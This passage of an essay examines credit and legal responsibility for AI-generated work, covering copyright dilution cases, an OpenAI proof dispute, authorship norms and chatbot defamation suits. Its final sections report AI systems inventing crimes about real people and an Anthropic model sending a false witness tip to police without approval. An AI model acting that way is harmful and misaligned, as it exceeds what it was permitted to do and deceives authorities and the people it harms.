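Suppose 10,000 romance novelists earn $100 million a year between them, and generated romances take a fifth of their sales. The novelists lose $20 million, or $2,000 each on average. No generated novel is substantially similar to any of theirs. Leave-one-out would give every novelist a value of zero, although removing all their books might make the model much worse at romance. Under dilution, a judge can consider that joint effect without deciding which novelist shaped which sentence.

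Chhabria raised the theory largely on his own in *Kadrey*. At the hearing he repeatedly asked whether generated works could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). He expected the worst effects on ordinary genre fiction and on writers not yet known. The Copyright Office had taken a similar view in its May 2025 report on training.

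Alsup had already rejected the idea in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. The difference in scale doesn't by itself explain why competition that copyright permits in small amounts should count against a developer in large amounts.

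Opponents have made that point in the OpenAI cases. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that copyright law gives Julia Quinn, who wrote *Bridgerton*, no right to stop readers from buying non-infringing AI-assisted romances instead. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Justice Department would count harm from a flood of new works only if copyright owners could link that harm to similar outputs or direct substitution.

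The argument is right about the competing novel, whose publisher would owe Quinn nothing even if every court accepted dilution. But the lawsuits are about the developer's copying of Quinn's books. Dilution matters only when a court decides whether to excuse copying, and a rival novelist who learned from *Bridgerton* normally read a lawful copy and made no others, so there was no copying to excuse.

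Another objection is that a judge who counts competition from non-infringing works against an AI developer might count it against a search tool that helps scholars write competing books. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also notes that the theory has little precedent, and that Chhabria answered with the policy argument that fair use has to account for major changes in technology.

Both sides tend to understate how hard it is to prove that copying caused lost sales. Suppose a model trained on novelists' books takes $20 million of their sales, and a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels would have taken $15 million. Then the copying cost the novelists $5 million. This comparison is realistic, since some developers already train only on such material. It takes one additional training run, not one for each book, but someone would still have to estimate how many readers the weaker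 model would have attracted.

Payment based on dilution would also be a poor match for influence. An illustrator who lost her commissions would get nothing if her pictures were not in the training data, although she faced the same competition as illustrators whose pictures were. The retired designer of the 1956 poster would get little, however much the poster contributed to the heron, because the designer has few sales left to lose.

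Some owners prefer to claim lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licences exist, so a developer that takes the work for free harms those markets. Critics find this circular, because the owner loses a fee only if the law requires one. Chhabria rejected the claim for lost fees in *Kadrey*, while Bibas accepted the loss of a licensing market as a harm in the Westlaw case.

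None of these rulings was based on dilution, since Chhabria's remarks were not necessary to his decision and ROSS was a direct competitor. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics in California, and the judge seems undecided. On 21 October 2026 she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue.

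### When the model contains the work

Two European rulings from November 2025 depended instead on whether protected works had been reproduced. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are a copy, even though nobody can read them there directly. European law lets developers copy works to analyse them unless the owner objects, but the court held that this exception does not cover keeping the lyrics in the model. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

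A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly ruled against Getty Images, a photo agency that sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs, but later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, which had appeared as watermarks on some generated pictures.

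The courts applied different laws to different facts, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. The songwriters could type a request and get their own lyrics back, but the photographers, whose pictures had only adjusted the model's parameters, had no comparable evidence. Under either decision, the 1956 designer would have no claim unless the image model could reproduce the poster.

### Finding out whether a work was used

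Owners can sue over training only if they know a developer used their work, and most don't know. Shimel writes that his own publishing company cannot tell which AI companies used its articles, or how often.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Models already on the market have until August 2027. The official template requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and the web domains from which they collected the most material, generally the top 10 percent. The designer could look up the poster in a named public dataset. But if the developer had taken it from a small aviation museum's website, the summary might not list that site.

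The proposed TRAIN Act in the United States would let copyright owners subpoena records that could confirm that a developer trained on their work. The owner would swear to a good-faith belief that this had happened, and a court clerk would then issue the subpoena, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content*. A developer that ignored the subpoena would be presumed to have copied the work. Senators and representatives of both parties sponsor the bill. A separate proposal, the CLEAR Act, would have developers file notices about copyrighted training material for a public database. Congress had passed neither by late November 2026, and both would have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

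A subpoena could give the designer enough evidence to join a lawsuit over training, though fair use might still defeat the suit. The records would show that the poster was one of 2 billion files, but not whether the heron would have looked different without it.

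## Who gets the credit for mathematics found by AI

Copyright covers the wording of a proof, but anyone may use the argument or the result, so the main reward is credit, which brings jobs, prizes and sometimes a theorem named after the mathematician. Credit is also easier to study in mathematics than in poster design, because taste isn't at issue. AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so people can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about who deserves credit for it.

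### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether, under these equations, the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the computer-checkable version in Lean took another 17. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that company representatives told reporters a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

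Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working along similar lines. They were extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid, which uses a carefully designed outside force to make the fluid blow up. They used several language models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Lean confirmed the result a week later, but they held it back while they tried to make the machine-written proof readable.

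Buckmaster says that he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, after a rumour about the work began to spread. Three days later he spoke twice with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, and learned that a model had proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes with forcing. The word "forced" alarmed him, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof took very little human input, but it turned out that a whole team had worked on it. OpenAI offered to publish a day after Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result, or to let Buckmaster alone write up the Navier–Stokes proof. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author, and that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He declined both offers.

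Bubeck says he approached the pair to give them credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes his first message to Alpöge, which offered to share everything and promised the pair "all the academic accolades". He learned only on the call that they had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. He denies asking to take Alpöge off the pair's own work. He thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof, and felt he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had used internal Anthropic models. He says Buckmaster met him with "a litany of slander". He has apologised for the remark about a career, which he says he took back immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Bubeck had acted with integrity.

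In both accounts, OpenAI offered to have Buckmaster present its proof without Alpöge. He had not seen it, so OpenAI was in effect offering him credit for explaining a proof that its agents had found.

### How the work could have reached OpenAI

Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his work and isn't accusing anyone. His unpublished ideas could have reached the agents by word of mouth, through someone reading the pair's Codex sessions, or through training on those sessions.

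| Route | Buckmaster's concern | OpenAI's answer | What would settle it, and who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | Alpöge received tips that OpenAI knew of their progress, and hardly anyone else was using forcing | A rumour prompted the effort, but nobody saw the pair's work | Dated prompts and staff messages (OpenAI); what the informants passed on (the informants) |
| Prompts | The pair put all their drafts into Codex | No person or AI system searched user data | Access logs for the sessions and the agents' messages (OpenAI) |
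| Training data | He asked whether OpenAI had trained on the sessions and got no answer | Prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system | Dated records of the training data (OpenAI); the pair's subscription plans and settings (both sides) |

Nobody disputes that a rumour started OpenAI's effort. On 1 September the company heard that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved, and it set its new model to work on all the open ones. The rumour seems to have been wrong, since the pair it concerned had solved only the Euler problem, which is not on the Clay list. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that rumours can now trigger so much AI effort that people will stop sharing promising ideas.

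It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI also heard about the method. The official problem comes in four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave different versions to separate groups of agents. The agents therefore didn't need a tip to try forcing. They could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. But staff moved agents from one problem to another and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups, so they had opportunities to favour forcing. The full set of prompts, which OpenAI says it offered to show the pair, would reveal whether they did.

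If the logs are complete, they could rule out fairly firmly that Codex sessions were read. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and an investigator could search these for phrases from the unpublished drafts. The Next Web reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the sessions were read, and Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said that the agents ran without live web access.

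OpenAI changed its position on training within two days. On 8 September the company wrote that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had improved its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next evening the company told the *New York Times* it was "impossible" for anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months to have affected the system, even through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the pair's earlier drafts, which date from a period when Buckmaster says progress was slow. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) notes that no evidence proves the model trained on the pair's private work. Training data attribution would probably not settle the question, because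 existing methods are unreliable and only OpenAI could run them.

Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. If OpenAI's account is right, an investigation would also help OpenAI, because the company can hardly clear itself by describing records that nobody else has seen. An outsider could read the logs without publishing them.

The most important influence on both proofs is already publicly known. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, calls the two men the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

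### Whose name goes on the paper

Readers normally take a name on a mathematics paper to mean that this person found the result, understands it and vouches for it. With AI, different people or programs may do these things, and mathematicians disagree about which of these contributions should earn a byline.

OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a 1946 question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, lists "OpenAI" as the only author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Bubeck objected when the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he considered the proof a company-wide achievement. The company byline is fair to the people who built and trained the model, but it leaves out everyone outside OpenAI, including the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from, and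 readers can't tell from it whom to ask about the proof.

Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). That is the most literal byline if the model did most of the finding, but most publishers, following the Committee on Publication Ethics, refuse it because a model can't vouch for anything. The objection is weaker for proofs checked in Lean, which are correct whoever wrote them. Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the famous problem, and to answer for missing citations, which Lean does not check. As a compromise, four physicists added Kevin Weil, an OpenAI product manager, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT on a February 2026 physics paper, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *What does generative AI mean for science?*

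The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) reserves both credit and responsibility for people. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and its *Signatories* list has 4,440 names. Under the declaration, human authors must answer for the correctness of the argument and the citations. If they cannot trace the ideas an AI tool drew on, they must say so in the paper.

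Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes be its author. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, replies in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that its authorship clause is a political statement, not a deduction from some universal concept of an author. Keeping authorship human also still lets people cite a model's result. But unless a paper discloses what the model did, readers will assume that its named author found the proof.

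In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman points out a weakness of citation, which is that mathematicians cite the results they use directly but not usually the results behind those. Suppose a person proves theorem A, a model uses A to prove B, and another model uses B to prove C. The paper on C cites only B, so the only person involved goes uncredited, although every citation is correct. As AI proofs multiply, more of the human work will lie two or more steps back.

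### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that usually the person frames the question and steers, while the AI agents propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims, try many proofs at once and abandon dead ends.

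The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, which Pagel says no human has read. Alpöge estimated that a readable version would run past 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct. So Claude and Alpöge found the proof, and a computer and its maintainers checked it, before anyone understood all of it. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, according to Michael Rubinstein's note *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At Alpöge's ratio of lines to pages, that would be about 1,100 pages, which a determined group could read.

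Alpöge's description of his own share is the best evidence available, but it is weak. Kim and colleagues' study suggests that people can easily misjudge their own share of work done with a chatbot. Authors also usually have a reason to exaggerate their part, while an employee of an AI company has a reason to play it down, because doing so makes the product look better. Bubeck's "very little human input" is weak evidence for the same reasons. The Leiden Declaration warns that company announcements tend to overstate what the tools did and undervalue the people whose earlier work made the result possible.

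The logs of Alpöge's sessions would be better evidence. They could show when he proposed an idea, when he rejected one of Claude's, and whether the finished proof depended on either. They would not show whether Claude would have found the proof without him. Testing that would require another attempt without his guidance, using a model that had never seen the proof.

### Credit for understanding

*Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) observes that mathematicians have long prized solving open problems partly because it is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something new and interesting. A solved problem now reveals much less about the person who submits it, and institutions have begun to ask for other evidence.

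Many discussions of credit start with whether authors disclose their use of AI. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to the same Quanta article on authorship. That figure doesn't show how many authors used AI, since those who disclosed nothing may have used none or may be hiding it. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, tried to study both AI use and honesty about it by opening every new paper in two fields over five days in September, noting any AI statement, and contacting authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. The essay's own statement lists four uses of AI, including a search for legal precedents and help remembering words, and states that a human wrote all the text.

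A detailed disclosure shows what the author did, but not how much credit it deserves. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and giving credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem or making the decisive observation. This resembles the leave-one-out rule that paid Ana and Ben nothing for their heron photographs because each was replaceable. Guo's proposal makes credit depend on the date, so a committee in 2027 may give none for a lemma that took a month of thought in 2024. It is also hard to tell whether a model could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's idea on its own, because a model that has trained on their papers or can look the idea up is not a fair test.

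Giovanni Mongardi makes a harsher argument in a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted. He compares buying a finished paper, learning its contents and rewriting it with prompting a model with a known question, understanding the answer and writing it up. Everyone condemns a mathematician who does the first, but some people accept the second. Mongardi sees no way to distinguish the two, and concludes that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. The argument works against claiming credit for the discovery, but less well against someone who says openly that a model found the proof and asks for credit only for explaining it. Buying a paper would also be much less deceptive if the buyer named the seller and claimed credit only for the explanation.

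STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and name their authors, and nobody may submit more than five. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

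A video is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and the rule requires only one author to appear. Questions are harder to prepare for. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring, and less on papers alone. They also want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", which rewards whoever reaches a result first.

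| Practice | Who gets the credit | What the credit is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's byline | The company | Finding, with the company vouching |
| Anthropic's byline | Claude | Finding |
| Signing "on behalf of" a model | An employee of the developer | The model's finding, with a person to vouch |
| Leiden Declaration | People only | Vouching, and the human work behind the result |
| Guo's subtraction | People | The part of the finding that AI could not reproduce |
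| STOC 2027 video | The authors | Understanding |

Students at the California Institute of Technology went through the same change within a few weeks. They had planned a "Mathathon" for 100 teams to attack open problems with AI, using $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching pledge from OpenAI. Several thousand people signed a letter against it, partly because they feared that AI companies would take the credit for the students' work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the two sides then agreed on a different contest, without either company, in which teams look for new proofs of old results and some spend two months writing them up with mentors. The organisers' list of long and difficult proofs includes one of more than 250 pages that fills a whole 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.

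## Who answers for harm done by generated work

Readers expect whoever signs a mathematics paper to vouch for it, even if a model found the proof. Similarly, when generated work does harm, the law often makes people or companies pay because of their role, such as publisher, seller, employer or signatory, regardless of who chose the words or the picture.

Suppose the festival's souvenir booklet has a biography of the star bassist, and the model that wrote it added that she once went to prison for stealing from a children's charity. She has no criminal record. Two promoters read the booklet and cancel her concerts, which costs her $20,000. Nobody at the festival or the developer meant to accuse her of anything. Even tracing the claim perfectly might lead only to true stories about other people.

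### Three rules for one false sentence

Under a fault rule, the bassist must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Her case against the committee is easier, because a member could have asked her to check the biography before it went to the printer. To win against the developer, she would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

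Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts developed the rule for physical things such as power tools and have hesitated to apply it to information. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. The sentence about the bassist looks more like the mushroom book than a flaw in an app's design, and product liability rarely covers a damaged reputation.

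The third rule makes people answer for their agents and their publications. An employer generally pays for harm that employees do in the course of their work, and a newspaper can be liable for a libel it merely repeats. English law has applied this even to a fictional character. In 1908 a newspaper ran a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones misbehaving in Dieppe. A real barrister of that name sued, and in 1909 the House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750, although the paper said it had never meant him.

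American law protects publishers more. A private person generally has to prove at least carelessness, and a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

| Rule | Festival committee | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Probably liable, since nobody checked | Liable only if it took less care than a reasonable developer |
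| Strict product liability | Not liable, since it did not make the software | Probably not liable, since the harm is to a reputation |
| Responsibility for publications | Liable in England unless it has a defence, and in the United States if careless | Unclear, since it gave the text only to the user |

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known American ruling on a false statement by a chatbot came from a Georgia court in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, ChatGPT also named the case as *Gottlieb v. Walters*, which did not exist. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the story, established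 within about 90 minutes that it was false, and never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient alone (Tedone, 2026). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) emphasises the warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and Riehl's admission that he had not believed the answer. This reasoning would not help the committee, because the promoters read about the bassist in a printed booklet with no warning in it.

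The second ground was fault. As the ABA Journal reports, Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up falsehoods about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, she reasoned, a developer would be liable for every error its language model made, however careful the developer was. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce invented answers industry-leading.

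Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a dominant company practically sets the industry standard by which a court judges it. A more optimistic commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, predicts that the ruling will encourage every developer to work on reducing errors. That seems right only if claimants can find out what more careful developers do and bring the evidence to court.

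Walters also counted as a public figure, and nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Someone suing a newspaper can try to prove actual malice by asking what the reporter believed. Nobody at OpenAI had formed any belief about Walters, so a public figure will find actual malice almost impossible to prove the first time a model produces a falsehood.

The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no loss. The law firm Benesch takes the ruling as a sign that courts are sceptical of such claims for now. But the ruling is poor evidence of how a judge would treat the bassist, because the reader in Walters's case didn't believe the statement and Walters lost nothing.

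### Suits that begin with a warning

A company has a weaker excuse if someone has already told it that its software is spreading a falsehood. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's answers stated that he was serving a life sentence, citing a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim, and later added that he had murdered three women. He says similar statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained.

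In prison, Keene had befriended Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence. The software may have merged the two men, which it could have done even if every page it drew on was accurate. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He has not yet had to prove his claims.

Google also failed in July 2026 to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory of actual malice, in which the chatbot's own output allegedly revealed Google's motives. That output is weak evidence, because if the model invents facts about Starbuck, it can also invent facts about Google's motives. Dated complaints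 and Google's internal replies to them would be much better evidence of what people there knew.

These suits could still fail, but the rulings allow claimants to seek such records. American law shields websites from liability for what other people post on them, but this protection probably does not cover sentences written by a company's own software.

Claimants may do better elsewhere. A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). In England, Tedone expects that someone in Walters's position would struggle to prove the "serious harm" that the law requires. She also expects that courts will have to decide who, if anyone, published a chatbot's answer, and thinks arguments based on disclaimers will weaken as people come to trust AI more.

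### A company's own chatbot

If a company puts a chatbot on its website to talk to customers, a court can more easily treat the answers as the company's own. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of the site, ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but received no refund.

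Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

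The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires fault, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The airline had supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal inferred carelessness from the error and the airline's failure to explain it. The ruling therefore comes close to making a company liable for its chatbot's errors whether or not it was careless. The chatbot may not have used a generative model, since the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. As a small claims decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

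### The lawyer who signs

Courts assign responsibility by role most clearly in the case of lawyers. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it cites. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in an injury suit against the airline Avianca. Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, which invented court decisions, and his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited. The judge punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after others had questioned whether they existed, but he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

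In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers over a filing against Walmart in which eight of the nine cited cases were fictitious. The lawyer who drafted it with his firm's AI tool paid $3,000, and two colleagues who signed it without reading it paid $1,000 each. The judge based each fine on the lawyer's conduct, but none of the three could shift any of their duty to the software.

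Nobody needed to know why the model had invented those cases. The rule is also fair to the signer, a paid professional who can look up a citation in a minute or two. The festival volunteer who typed the prompt for the booklet is unpaid, lacks that training, and may not have known that models invent criminal convictions.

### Europe's new rule for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity.

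A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. The maker can't use contract terms to escape liability to an injured person. If a third party's mistake contributed to the harm, the maker still owes the injured person the full amount but may try to recover some of it from the third party.

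The rules of evidence matter most for generated work. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

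The company that holds the logs has to show that its product was not to blame, so an injured person does not have to explain how billions of parameters produced a sentence. This avoids much of the difficulty of tracing an output. One defence open to the company is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could hardly use it to excuse invented facts in general, since everyone in the industry knows that models produce them.

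Under the directive, the bassist would still have a claim only if the accusation had made her ill. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not damage to reputation or lost income on its own.

It also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The rule therefore doesn't cover a mushroom guide, though it does cover an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that wrongly describes a mushroom as edible is more like the book or the app.

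A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped the bassist more. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of a duty of care caused the harmful output, once the claimant had shown the breach. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year.

Two bills in the US Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail.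 Like the TRAIN Act, both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 2027.

### What the terms of service do

AI companies use their terms of service to move risk to the user. OpenAI's terms have given users whatever rights the company has in an output, "if any". As AEI notes, the terms also require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy". OpenAI has limited its liability to individual users to $100 or the fees they paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. The user therefore bears nearly all the responsibility for mistakes in a picture or text that may have no copyright owner.

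Business customers get better terms on copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised many business customers that they will defend them against lawsuits claiming that an output infringes copyright, and pay any resulting damages. The promises come with conditions. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to keep its content filters on, and a customer who deliberately tries to copy a work loses the protection. These promises would not cover harm from a false statement about a person.

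The bassist never agreed to any terms, so they can't limit what she claims from anyone. They matter when the committee has paid her $20,000 and tries to recover it from the developer, because under them the committee would probably get $100.

### A tip that nobody approved

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, posing as a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which carries a report by ABC News, the model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not cover ordinary web forms. No person approved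 the tip before the model sent it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and on 7 October told the police, who had not known about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in their records marked as spam, so no detective had seen it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company also briefed the White House and said it was changing its training.

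The company therefore answered for the tip by admitting what had happened and promising to do better. No individual did so publicly, and the reports mention no penalty. Knowingly sending the police a false story may be a crime, but nobody at Anthropic knew about this one. The company's responsibility is easier to establish here than in *Walters*, because no outside user shared it. Its own staff ran the model and wrote instructions that did not cover web forms, and the police had never accepted a disclaimer.

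If detectives had questioned an innocent man because of the tip, he could have argued that those instructions were careless. But he would probably never have learned that a model sent the tip unless Anthropic told him. Liability of any kind depends on someone keeping records, searching them and reporting what they find, and in this case only Anthropic could do that.

### Should the role decide?

Assigning responsibility by role largely solves the problem of who answers for a result that no one person decided, and it takes little investigation. The bassist can read the committee's name on the booklet. Moffatt could sue the airline without asking whether a programmer, a supplier or a training example had caused the error. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold companies accountable for the harm their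 chatbots cause.

The main risk is that people with little control over a system have to pay for the harm it does. Air Canada could test, correct or remove its chatbot. A café owner who rents one from a supplier may not be able to see its instructions, let alone its training data, but is as easy to blame as the festival's volunteer. Insurance could spread the cost, but interest in policies that exclude AI is growing, according to a July 2026 headline on Claims Journal's site.

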